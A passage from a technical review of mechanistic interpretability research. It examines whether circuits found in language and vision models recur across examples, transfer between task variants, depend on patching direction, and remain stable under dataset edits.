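| Heads and blocks, relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Heads and blocks recur across examples but are hardly specific to the task. Neurons are much more specific, but few of them recur. Li and Subramani found a similar pattern when they replaced the units' activity with an average instead of zero.

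So a reuse of 88.6% is weak evidence that researchers have found the mechanism for a task, because a component that every computation needs will also appear in every example of addition. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits of all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of these heads mostly attended to the beginning-of-text marker, which is the same in every prompt.

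The method nearly guarantees high reuse in the two Gemma models. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so an example's circuit has 24 components. A block contains 9,216 neurons and tends to score much higher than a single head, and on average 20 to 24 of the components were blocks, depending on the task. If each example's circuit were 24 of the 26 blocks chosen at random, every block would appear in about 92% of the circuits, reuse would be 100%, and all tasks would have the same circuit. Disabling nearly every MLP block would presumably ruin performance on any task, so the specificity gap would also be close to zero.

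This doesn't explain the whole result, because most components in the Llama and Qwen circuits are heads, and the specificity gaps there are also small. Li and Subramani also took pairs of tasks and disabled only the components that belonged to one task's circuit but not the other's. This usually harmed other tasks about as much as the task whose components were disabled. The exception was addition, where disabling the exclusive components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

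Circuits can recur even when a model can barely do the task. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, through its training. Reuse was highest near the beginning and then declined, although accuracy was around chance for most of training. The circuits also depended more on the method used to find them than on the task. For heads and blocks, EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while EAP-IG and relevance patching circuits for the same task had an index of 0.23.

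The low figure for neurons shows that few neurons recur in most examples' circuits, but it doesn't show that each example has an entirely separate mechanism. A neuron that appears in 49% of the circuits adds nothing to reuse, because it falls just below the threshold. If many neurons fell just below it, two examples' circuits could share many of their neurons while reuse stayed near zero.

Components may also recur across inputs because the prompts share wording. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis in Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders. On indirect object identification, 256 features appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits, yet disabling all of them left accuracy at 100%. Disabling each example's own top 10% of features reduced the probability of the correct name by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the shared features represent the prompt template,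 while the features that select the name differ from example to example.

This is the clearest evidence against relying on recurrence, but the comparison is not quite fair, because an example's own circuit contained about 1,100 to 3,100 features and so this test disabled many more features. Disabling the same number of random features from the same example would show how much of the damage came from the number alone.

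### One sentence's circuit on another sentence

In GPT-2 small, circuits sometimes can't replace one another, which makes the differences between them matter more. One example uses two sentences from the subject-verb agreement task. The first begins "The senators like to watch television shows and", and its corrupted version starts with "The senator likes". The second begins "The teachers the parent", as in "the teachers the parent likes", and its corrupted version has "parents" instead of "parent".

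The circuit for the senators sentence has 712 edges and the circuit for the teachers sentence has 754. They share 164 edges, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.13. The scores below are the probability of the correct verb form minus the probability of the incorrect one.

| Sentence | Full model | Its own circuit | The other sentence's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senators | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| Teachers | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

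The circuit from the teachers sentence preserves 73% of the full model's score on the senators sentence. The circuit from the senators sentence changes the score on the teachers sentence from 0.072 to −0.224, so the model favours the wrong verb form.

The score can be negative even if the circuit didn't push the model the wrong way, because everything outside the circuit keeps its activity from the corrupted sentence, "The teachers the parents", which needs a plural verb. If the circuit carried no relevant information, the score would stay at the corrupted sentence's value, which is probably negative too. The effect is reversed only if −0.224 is below that value. Otherwise, the circuit failed to respond to the change from "parents" to "parent".

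In either case, the circuit does not carry over, plausibly because the verb agrees with the first noun in the senators sentence but with the second noun in the teachers sentence. The two sentences also come from different templates, and circuits often depend on the template.

Other very poor scores on single sentences result more from the metric than from the circuit. Faithfulness divides by b − b′, the difference between the full model's scores on the clean and corrupted inputs, so when those scores are nearly equal, even a small error produces a very large ratio. A circuit whose score is off by 0.02 misses perfect faithfulness by 0.04 when the difference is 0.5, but by 20 when the difference is 0.001.

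In GPT-2 small, for example, on one sentence of the form "The keys from the cabinets", the faithfulness score of a circuit with 31 edges was 0.27 away from perfect, while a larger circuit's was about 80 away. Across sentences of this form, the worst faithfulness scores tended to occur where b − b′ was close to zero, while the unscaled error tended to grow with b − b′. So when a sentence had an extreme faithfulness score, the circuit's output was often quite close to the full model's.

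Division is only part of the explanation. When the model only weakly prefers one verb form, the effect is spread over more edges, and the highest-ranked ones account for a smaller share of it than when the preference is strong. A circuit of the same size therefore leaves out more of the effect. This is a real limitation of fixed-size circuits, but it is much milder than a score of 80 suggests.

So it is reasonable to treat most extreme faithfulness scores as harmless. But the metric can't explain the failure on the teachers sentence, because the scores for that sentence are differences in probability and involve no division that could inflate them.

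### Effects that depend on the rest of the network

Even an unchanged component can have different effects on different inputs, because its output is added to everything else in the residual stream and later layers apply nonlinear operations to the sum.

Suppose a later neuron sums its inputs and outputs the sum minus 1, or 0 if the sum is below 1, and patching raises a component's contribution to the sum from 0 to 1. If the rest of the network contributes 0, the neuron's output stays at 0. If the rest contributes 0.5, the output rises by 0.5, and if the rest contributes 1, it rises by 1. Patching changes the component by the same amount each time, but the effect depends on what the rest of the network has computed from the input.

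Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured this dependence using four runs of the model. Write Y(m, r) for the output measure when the component has the activity m and everything that bypasses it has the activity r. Each can be clean or corrupted. Then

- Denoising effect: D = Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)
- Noising effect: N = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, clean)
- Interaction: N − D

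Both effects compare a clean component with a corrupted one, but the rest of the network is corrupted for D and clean for N. (N has the opposite sign from S, so a positive value means the component helps.) If the interaction is zero, the component's effect is the same in both settings.

In GPT-2 small, a component's effect can vary greatly. On 1,000 pairs of indirect object prompts, restoring head 9 in layer 9, which copies the answer to the output, raised the logit difference by an average of 2.575. Corrupting the same head in an otherwise clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294. The interaction is −2.281. One could call this head the most important in the model or a fairly minor one, depending on the direction of patching.

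Heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. Restoring one of them in a corrupted run does little, because the later heads that would use its information still lack the other information they need. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined nine heads that help detect the repetition. All nine ranked among the top 26 of the model's 144 heads by noising, but only one did by denoising.

Sometimes the effect changes sign. Head 2 in layer 11 normally makes the model worse at the task, and corrupting it raises the logit difference by 0.36. After the researchers disabled the main heads that copy the answer, corrupting the same head lowered the logit difference by 0.24. The 118 heads outside the published 26-head circuit showed a similar reversal as a group. Corrupting them lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was also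 corrupted. Whether a head helps may therefore depend on whether other heads are intact, even for a single sentence.

In these examples, interventions change the state of other heads, but a new input changes it too. If a sentence leaves the main copying heads inactive, a backup head may matter much more than it does on average. Patching the backup head across a thousand typical sentences would not reveal this.

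Vaidvanathan and colleagues also prove a limit on the size of the interaction:

|interaction| ≤ (change in the component) × (change in what bypasses it) × (maximum curvature)

The two changes are the lengths of the differences in activity between the clean and corrupted runs. Curvature measures how far the later computation is from linear in the relevant range. The interaction disappears if the later computation is linear there, or if either the component or its bypass is the same in both runs.

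Closely matched pairs of inputs tend to have small interactions. In GPT-2 small, noising and denoising ranked the heads almost identically on subject-verb agreement, where the inputs differ by one word (a rank correlation of 0.996). On indirect object identification, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three different names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three different names was only 0.15. Two separately filmed bowling clips differ in many more details than these prompts do, so one would expect large interactions.

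But a small interaction on a close pair is limited evidence that the component's effect will be similar on other inputs. The rest of the network hardly changes between the two runs, so the experiment tests the component in only two nearly identical settings. On a different sentence, the rest of the network may be in a state that neither run covered.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

An average effect can be positive because a component helps a little on every input, or because it helps a lot on some and does nothing on others. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, describes a sparse-autoencoder feature that seemed important for indirect object identification across the whole dataset but was involved only in prompts where the repeated name comes first, as in "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to".

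The standard deviation gives some warning of such cases. If a component has the same effect on half the inputs and none on the other half, the standard deviation of its effect equals the mean. That ratio is within the range Méloux and colleagues often found for approximate scores, so a real split in the data could easily be mistaken for approximation error.

A component can have no effect on some inputs even when the standard deviation is half the mean. For example, a component that adds 0.5 to the logit difference on 80% of inputs and nothing on the other 20% has a mean effect of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2. By Cantelli's inequality, 20% is also the largest possible share of inputs with a zero or negative effect at this ratio. The earlier figure of 2% assumed a bell curve, which effects that depend on sentence type need not follow.

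Averaging can hide the fact that a component has opposite effects on different inputs. If a component adds 0.6 on 70% of inputs and subtracts 0.4 on the rest, its average effect is 0.30. If it adds 0.5 on half the inputs and subtracts 0.5 on the other half, its average effect is zero. A ranking by average effect would leave this second component out of the circuit, although it matters on every input.

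Medicine has similar cases. Vaidvanathan and colleagues cite a study in which drinking alcohol seemed to promote infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people but prevent it in older people. The average effect across all participants would depend mostly on how many people of each age took part.

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* gives an example from steering, in which researchers add a fixed vector to a model's activity to make some answer more likely. On a set of questions about gun rights, the average probability of the intended answer rose smoothly as the researchers added more of the vector. But on a significant fraction of the questions, steering lowered that probability.

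Faithfulness has the same weakness if researchers calculate it from dataset averages. Suppose the full model scores 1 on each of two inputs and 0 on their corrupted versions, while a circuit scores 1.8 on the first input and 0.2 on the second. The circuit averages 1, so its faithfulness is perfect, although it is wrong by 0.8 on each input. Calculating faithfulness separately for each input would expose this error, but it would bring back the extreme values that arise when b − b′ is close to zero. Reporting the unscaled error for each input avoids both problems.

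The note recommends reporting the variance alongside the mean, which is a good minimum, but the variance does not show which inputs differ or why. A plot of the per-pair effects would show whether they form one cluster or two, and separate averages for each sentence order, template or scene would test specific explanations. The note also suggests measuring how much of the variance a suspected factor explains, such as the order of the names. Researchers should choose these factors before looking at the results, because anyone who divides a dataset in enough ways will eventually find a subgroup with the desired effect. They also should not remove awkward examples until the variance looks small.

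## Whether one task has one mechanism

An average effect describes one mechanism only if the model processes all the inputs in the dataset in much the same way. Inputs that share a task label may not meet this condition, because people choose the labels and a network need not group its inputs the way people do. Researchers usually assume that they do meet it. They write about "the IOI circuit" as if GPT-2 small had a single way of finding the indirect object, and step 5 of the argument from the bowling clips relies on the same assumption about other videos.

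Two studies from 2026 disagree less than they seem to about whether one task has one mechanism, because they varied different things and compared circuits in different ways. Wu and colleagues argue that nobody may ever find a complete circuit for a task, because models use different circuits for different templates. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that circuits can look different and still carry out the same computation.

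### Shared edges and interchangeable circuits

The structural overlap between a circuit for task A and a circuit for task B is the share of edges they have in common, usually measured by the Jaccard index. Functional transfer is how well the circuit for B reproduces the model's behaviour on A. High overlap does not guarantee transfer, as the circuits for capitals and categories showed, and circuits that share few edges may still be able to replace each other.

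*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) measures both. Its transfer test measures the faithfulness of B's edges on inputs from A, without copying any activity from B. A circuit can therefore pass even if its edges carry different information in the two tasks. Copying activity from one scene into another, as in the robot experiments, is a stricter test in this respect.

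### Circuits that follow the template

Wu and colleagues took 1,000 subject-verb agreement sentences in several templates and identified a circuit in GPT-2 small for each one separately. The templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group but sharing almost no edges across groups. The circuits were large enough to come within 0.2 of perfect faithfulness on average, so poor circuits are unlikely to explain the split. Circuits also depended on the template in the indirect object and greater-than tasks, and in Pythia-160M, another small language model.

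Since people can phrase a task in countless ways, Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete task circuit may be out of reach, and that changing a known circuit may have unexpected effects on a new template. They also infer that the model runs redundant algorithms for a task that a person would solve with one. This inference goes beyond their evidence, which mainly concerns the edges in each circuit. The circuits for the senators and teachers sentences shared few edges, yet one circuit preserved most of the model's score on the other circuit's sentence.

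They also tested whether sparse models, which are trained to have few nonzero weights, use one circuit for all templates. Overlap between templates rose with sparsity. But on one of the two coding tasks, overlap between different tasks rose about as much, so the circuits may have shared more edges simply because the model had fewer to choose from.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, studied what a template changes inside the model by tracing the signals that make each attention head attend where it does. They start from the components that directly raise the logit of the correct name. For each attention head among these, they find the earlier components whose output steered its attention, then repeat the search from those components. This gives a circuit for every prompt without any corrupted input. When comparing two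 circuits, they count an edge as shared only if it connects the same components and carries its signal along the same direction.

The indirect object prompts had 15 wordings and both orders of the names. GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly into groups by name order, with no clear effect of wording. Pythia-160M's circuits formed smaller groups that followed the wording. So two models can perform the same task but be sensitive to different features of the prompt.

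Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, which copies the answer to the output, belongs to the circuit for both name orders but receives different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name, and the head finds it through a signal that marks the second item in a pair. In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the answer is the first name, so that signal cannot identify it, and the head uses more general cues about parallel and repeated words. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues regard them as suggestive. The measured difference between the signals does not depend on the descriptions. The combined signals from the final word that steer the head point in partly opposite directions for the two name orders.

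The multilingual model mGPT showed a similar pattern when Franco and colleagues gave it the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. It reused components across languages, but some signals were specific to one language. Finding the same head in two circuits is therefore weak evidence that the head does the same thing in both.

### Testing 136 pairs of variants

Overlap alone cannot show whether one circuit could replace another. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) reports the largest test of transfer within tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: indirect object identification, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and has to name the contents of one. Paired variants differ in one respect, such as the number of boxes, the wording of the sum,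 or whether the people have names or are "Person X" and "Person Y".

For each variant, they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of edges as its circuit. They measured the faithfulness of each circuit on 200 test prompts from its own variant and from the other variant in the pair. The models were GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, though only Llama was suitable for the addition task.

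A transferred circuit will rarely match the target variant's own circuit exactly, so the study needed a rule for what counts as a failure. For each variant, it redrew the test prompts twice with replacement, measured the faithfulness of the variant's own circuit on both samples, and took the difference, repeating this 2,000 times. The variant's noise floor is the value that 95% of these differences stay below. The median noise floor was 5.6 percentage points, but it reached 21.9 on entity binding. A transfer fails if the transferred circuit's faithfulness falls below that of the target's own circuit by more than the larger of the two variants' noise floors.

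| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions, which counts against the assumption that a task label guarantees a common circuit. But 101 of the pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly describe that one task. All nine sequence completion pairs transferred both ways.

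One of the largest gaps is between questions about the first and the eighth of eight boxes. On eighth-box questions in Qwen, the circuit found on those questions has a faithfulness of 0.93, while the circuit found on first-box questions scores 0.27. (The study's main text gives 0.93 as the first-box circuit's score on its own questions, but the full results list it as 0.80.) The eighth-box circuit scores 1.22 on first-box questions, so this pair counts as a one-way transfer.

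The position of the box matters less than this comparison suggests. The first-box circuit scores between 0.68 and 0.89 on questions about boxes two to seven, and falls to 0.27 only on the last box. That box comes immediately before the question, so the model may have an additional way of finding what is in it.

#### What the one-way transfers mean

Rai and colleagues suggest that when transfer is one-way, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap. But one-way transfer can also happen because one circuit is poor. In Qwen, the circuit for three boxes has a faithfulness of only 0.41 on its own prompts. It does not transfer to any other list length, while the circuits for those lengths all score at least 0.82 on three boxes. All six pairs involving this circuit therefore count as one-way transfers, although the most likely explanation is that EAP-IG found a poor circuit.

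The noise floor measures only how much a fixed circuit's score depends on the test prompts, so it doesn't show how much the circuit itself would change with new discovery prompts. When Rai and colleagues found circuits on separate halves of one variant's data, the two circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.58. Repeating discovery and then the transfer test would show how many of the 86 one-way results are stable.

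The rule is also too lenient on circuits that overshoot, because it penalises only a shortfall. The circuit for eight boxes passes on two boxes with a faithfulness of 1.98, although it produces almost twice the effect it should reproduce.

#### The seven failures in both directions

Pairs that fail in both directions are better evidence of different mechanisms, because one poor circuit usually causes failure in only one direction. The table gives the shortfalls in percentage points.

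| Model | Variants | First variant's circuit on the second | Second variant's circuit on the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Names, letters | 27.0 | 12.7 |
| Llama | Names, letters | 14.2 | 10.1 |
| Qwen | Names, letters | 7.8 | 26.9 |
| Llama | Three people, extra sentence | 6.4 | 24.2 |
| Llama | First box, eighth box | 39.0 | 18.1 |
| Qwen | Third box, eighth box | 53.8 | 12.1 |
| Qwen | Fourth box, eighth box | 30.1 | 5.9 |

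Some of these failures are marginal. The eighth-box circuit scores 0.92 on fourth-box questions, compared with 0.98 for the circuit found on them, a gap that barely exceeds the noise floor. The most consistent failure comes from changing names to letters, where transfer fails in both directions in all three models. But this changes more than the vocabulary, because the letter prompts end in "Person", which a letter has already followed three times. The model could therefore partly rely on copying a repeated sequence.

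Structural overlap would not have predicted these outcomes well. The median Jaccard index was 0.45 for pairs of circuits that transferred in neither direction, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one direction and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both. In Llama, the circuits for adding two and three numbers had an index of 0.36 but were equally faithful on each other's prompts. The fourth-box and eighth-box circuits in Qwen had a higher index, 0.48, but transferred in neither direction.

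Transfer tests can also miss differences in mechanism. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on prompts where the answer is the second name scores 0.55 on prompts where the answer is the first name. The circuit found on the first-name prompts themselves scores 0.59, which is close enough for the transfer to succeed by the rule of Rai and colleagues. But Franco and colleagues found that different signals enter the same head for these two name orders. The same edges can be enough for both orders while carrying different information.

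### A faithful circuit made from two tasks

Rai and colleagues tested whether a low faithfulness score would reveal that a dataset contains several mechanisms. They mixed 600 prompts, half of them additions and half entity binding questions, and found a single circuit in Llama for the whole set. The table compares its faithfulness with that of circuits found on each task alone.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
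|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit can perform the other's task, but the mixed circuit performs both tasks at least as well as the single-task circuits do. High faithfulness on a varied dataset is therefore no evidence that the model uses one mechanism for all of it.

The method mostly combined parts of the two single-task circuits. In the mixed circuit, 28% of edges belong to both of them, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the entity binding circuit and 2% to neither.

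The mixed circuit has room for both tasks because 5% of Llama's edges is about 50,000. It contains only 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it is equally faithful on addition. More than half of the addition circuit was therefore unnecessary, at least by this measure. A much smaller edge limit might produce a circuit that is faithful on only one task, or less faithful on both.

All ten combinations of model and task pair gave a similar result with EAP-IG, as did seven of nine with plain EAP. One exception was addition and entity binding in Llama, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding. Exact patching was computationally feasible only in GPT-2 small, where a circuit found on a mixture of indirect object and sequence completion prompts scored 0.84 on the former and 0.46 on the latter. Rai and colleagues therefore claim only that this kind of mixing can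 happen.

A task with a single name can have a similar problem. One dataset for GPT-2 small pools both name orders of the indirect object task. The circuit found on it has a faithfulness of 0.73 on the pool and 0.76 when the answer is the second name, but only 0.40 when the answer is the first. The pooled score doesn't show that the circuit leaves out most of the effect for one order.

### Grouping the examples first

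The remedy that Rai and colleagues propose is to divide the dataset before looking for circuits. Their version works as follows:

1. Score every edge separately for each example.
2. For each example, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress these sets to 20 numbers per example and group similar examples with a standard clustering algorithm.
4. Find one circuit for each group with an existing method.
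5. Test every circuit on held-out examples to see which ones it explains.

The algorithm groups examples without using the task labels, and on mixtures of different tasks, every group contained examples from only one task. But the number of groups is not a count of mechanisms. The algorithm divided a mixture of two tasks in GPT-2 small into seven groups, and the sequence completion groups did not match the variants that Rai and colleagues had created.

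Within a task, the number of groups was set to the number of known variants, because the automatic choice produced too many. The algorithm largely separated the variants in the seven pairs that failed both ways. The circuits of the resulting groups showed a clear division in faithfulness for four of these pairs and a weaker one for a fifth, while random groups showed a division for two. Among the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones.

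Grouping examples is therefore useful for suggesting where mechanisms may differ, but it is least reliable where the difference is subtle. Because the grouping depends on edge scores, it can also separate examples whose circuits look different but are interchangeable.

### Circuits that differ but do the same work

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for such a case by varying how common the words in a prompt were while keeping the task and sentence pattern fixed. Each prompt contains five words, then a target word, then ten distracting words, then the first five words again, and the model has to continue with the target. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt come from a single frequency band, defined by how often words occur in the training text. A fifth condition mixes the bands in their natural proportions.

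They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model and condition, they drew three separate datasets and ran ACDC on each, which gave 75 circuits. Pythia-70M performed poorly on the task, so the results for the four larger models are more informative.

Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band. In Pythia-1.4B, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between them. The gap was statistically reliable but tiny compared with the differences between repeated runs on the same band. Without those repeated runs, the low overlap between bands could be mistaken for specialisation.

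The circuits also transferred well between bands. In the four larger models, average accuracy was only two or three percentage points lower on other bands than on the circuit's own. The edges common to all five conditions were not enough to recover the circuits' performance, and in Pythia-1.4B they retained only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the edges that appeared in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the gap to the full circuits' performance.

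This pattern would make sense if the model has several routes for the same information and ACDC keeps different ones each time. ACDC removes edges one by one, and each removal affects how important the remaining edges seem. Small differences in the data can therefore determine which of two interchangeable edges it keeps.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also added what they call band-specific edges to the common core and compared the accuracy gain on the edges' own band with the gain on other bands. In Pythia-1.4B, the gains were 75.6 and 73.3 percentage points respectively, so 97% of the benefit transferred. The lowest figure was 81%, in Pythia-70M. I find this less persuasive than the transfer of whole circuits. In every model, the gain on the edges' own band equals the entire gap between the core and the full circuit, so the added edges seem to include those shared by three or four conditions,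 which we would expect to improve accuracy on several bands.

Another experiment copied the activity at the final word from a donor prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output switched to the donor's target at least 94% of the time, and donors from the same band did no better. But this result comes from the layer where copying worked best, which was close to the end of the network in most models. The activity there may already contain the answer, so the result shows that the bands share a format for the answer but gives little evidence of how the model found it.

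#### Could the method have found a real difference?

Transfer can also appear successful because the test cannot detect different mechanisms. To check for this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task that requires one of two known methods, depending on a cue in the first token of the prompt. With one cue, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy the word that followed it. With the other, it has to answer from a table memorised in training instead of from the prompt.

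Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, disabling the attention heads in the last three of four layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, while disabling the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse. So before looking for circuits, the researchers already knew that copying and memorisation used separate routes.

In all six models, the method distinguished the rules. The average Jaccard index was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. Circuits for the same rule also transferred almost perfectly to new data, but the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

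This control makes the word-frequency result much more convincing, since it shows that the method can detect a failure to transfer. But the two routes are unusually easy to distinguish, because one depends on attention and the other on MLP blocks. The control doesn't show that the method would detect one head using two different signals, as one does in GPT-2 small.

#### Why whole components transfer too easily

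The result also depends on testing individual edges. Many studies instead keep a component's entire output if the circuit contains any edge from it. If a head feeds 200 later components and the circuit includes only one of those connections, the other 199 also carry clean activity under this looser test, even though the discovery method excluded them.

In Pythia-1.4B, this raised the accuracy of the core common to all five conditions from about 12% to about 97%, the 85-percentage-point increase mentioned earlier. In Pythia-70M, the increase was 22 points. The core touches many components, so restoring all their outputs restores most of the network's computation. Two circuits that use the same components but different connections would score the same on this test, and both might seem to transfer perfectly.

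### How far the results agree

| Study | What changed in the input | What the circuits consisted of | How the study compared them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Sentence template | Edges | Mainly overlap |
| Franco and colleagues | Name order, wording, language | Edges with the signals they carry | Overlap and signal similarity |
| Rai and colleagues | Length, position, wording, type of name or label | The top 5% of edges | Faithfulness by logit difference, and overlap |
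| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Word frequency | Edges selected by ACDC | Accuracy after transfer, and overlap |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers varied. Swapping common words for rare ones leaves the positions and the rule unchanged. A new template can change which noun the verb agrees with, or whether the answer comes first or second.

Two of the studies used subject-verb agreement, so they give the closest comparison. Wu and colleagues changed the template and found groups of circuits with almost no overlap. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept one six-token pattern and varied the frequency of the nouns. They found that circuits from different frequency bands overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated runs on one band. The circuits also transferred well between bands, and only one of five models showed a statistically reliable advantage, of 1.9 percentage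 points, on the circuit's own band. The two studies used different models and discovery methods, so the comparison is not controlled, but it fits the idea that structure matters more than word frequency.

The standard for successful transfer also matters. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands were 71.7% accurate on the rare ones. Rai and colleagues would probably have counted this as one-way transfer. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to circuit size, since the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges of the common-word circuits. In the agreement task, where rare-noun circuits were not consistently larger, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

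Accuracy and logit difference can also give different results for the same circuit. A circuit that halves the correct word's lead may still rank it first, which leaves accuracy unchanged but reduces faithfulness to about 0.5. Some of the broad transfer between frequency bands could therefore be weaker than it appears from accuracy.

Finally, the mechanisms for different inputs look more alike when they are described in coarser units. Li and Subramani found that heads and MLP blocks recur across examples far more often than individual neurons do. The signals in GPT-2 small are a similar reason for caution. Whether two inputs "use the same mechanism" depends partly on whether we mean the same heads, the same connections or the same information passing through them.

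Together, these studies make it unsafe to assume one mechanism per task, but they don't support assuming one mechanism per template either. Running the same discovery method on one model, varying both template and word frequency and repeating each combination, would settle more than another comparison of published circuits.

### What transfer would mean for a circuit from one pair

A circuit found on a single pair of inputs can't combine mechanisms from different examples, so it avoids the mixing problem. But it doesn't show which other inputs the model processes in the same way, though a transfer test can provide some evidence about this.

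If the circuit is faithful on a second pair, its edges are sufficient there too. That supports extending the claim to inputs that differ from the first pair in the same way. For example, a bowling circuit that works on another lane still needs to be tested on other camera angles. This result also doesn't prove that the edges carry the same information in both pairs or that the model normally depends on them, since a network can have several sufficient routes.

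The circuit must also be small enough that it could fail on the second pair. ViViT has only 24 attention and MLP blocks, so a circuit that keeps most of them would probably work on almost any video. A circuit of the same size from an unrelated task is a good comparison. If the unrelated circuit does equally well on the second pair, the transfer is not evidence of a common mechanism.

If a circuit found on one pair of inputs fails to transfer to a second, the failure shows that the circuit is not sufficient for the second pair, so the researcher can't present it as a general explanation. The model may still use the same mechanism for both pairs. The original circuit may have left out edges that hardly mattered on the first pair, or the faithfulness score may be unreliable because the model barely distinguishes the second pair's two inputs.

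The next step is to find a circuit on the second pair, check that each circuit is faithful on its own pair, and test whether the second circuit also works on the first pair. If it does, the first circuit was probably incomplete or covers only part of a broader mechanism. If both circuits are faithful on their own pairs but neither works on the other's, the researcher has reason to make separate claims about two kinds of input, and should test each claim on more inputs of that kind.

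## Circuits that survive changes in examples or settings

In a transfer test, researchers try a finished circuit on new inputs. Researchers can also rerun the search that found the circuit, using other examples or settings, and check whether the same components turn up. A circuit is stable if it hardly changes between searches.

A circuit is correct if the model really uses its components for the behaviour, and stability doesn't guarantee this. A program that returned the same 100 edges for every dataset would be perfectly stable but useless. A correct circuit can also be unstable, because when several edges perform the same function, a search may keep different ones each time, as the word-frequency circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest. The low overlaps that Méloux and colleagues found under bootstrapping are therefore a reason to doubt the circuits, but they don't prove that any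 one of them is wrong.

Stability also differs from some other recent guarantees for circuits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that a fixed circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full model's output for every input in a region, such as all slightly altered copies of an image. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) computes confidence intervals for how well a circuit reproduces the model under a stated distribution of interventions. Both guarantees concern faithfulness, so a circuit could meet either one even if a slightly different dataset would have led to a different circuit.

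### Deleting examples at random

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) provide a stability guarantee for circuits. Their main experiments use ResNet-101, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The circuits' components are channels, which each respond to some pattern wherever it occurs in the picture. For each of 100 classes, they looked for the channels the network needs to recognise that class.

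The ordinary method uses no corrupted input. It scores every channel on photographs of the class and keeps a fixed share of the highest-scoring channels in each layer. The default score is relevance, an estimate of how much the channel contributed to the network's answer. The certified method repeats this search many times:

1. Delete each photograph from the dataset with a probability of 0.6.
2. Find a circuit using the remaining photographs.
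3. Repeat both steps with new random deletions (1,000 times in the experiments), and count how often each channel is chosen.
4. Keep a channel if it is chosen more than 95% of the time, and reject it if it is left out more than 95% of the time. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves the channel out of the final circuit.

A statistical test allows for the fact that a limited number of runs can only estimate these frequencies.

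The guarantee concerns edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. With a deletion probability p and a threshold τ, the decisions are protected against up to r edits:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

For the default settings, log(0.55) / log(0.6) = 1.17, so r = 1. The method therefore protects against a change to one photograph out of the 50 in each class.

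The formula comes from *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023), a defence against attackers who disguise malware by changing a few bytes of a program. Random deletions also protect against replacements. If somebody replaces one photograph, then in 60% of runs the method deletes that photograph anyway, and the remaining dataset is the same as it would have been without the replacement. Only the other 40% of runs can come out differently, so a channel chosen 95% of the time before the edit will be chosen at least 55% of the time after it and keep its majority. After two replacements, both photographs are missing in only 36% of runs (0.6²). The channel's frequency could then fall to 31%, so the guarantee covers only one edit.

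This calculation also shows that the guarantee is weaker than Anani and colleagues claim. They write that the certified circuit stays unchanged, but they prove only that each channel keeps its majority. A frequency of 55% is a majority, but it is well below the 95% threshold. If researchers reran the whole procedure on the edited dataset, they would not reject a channel they had previously kept, but they might have to abstain on it, which would remove it from the circuit.

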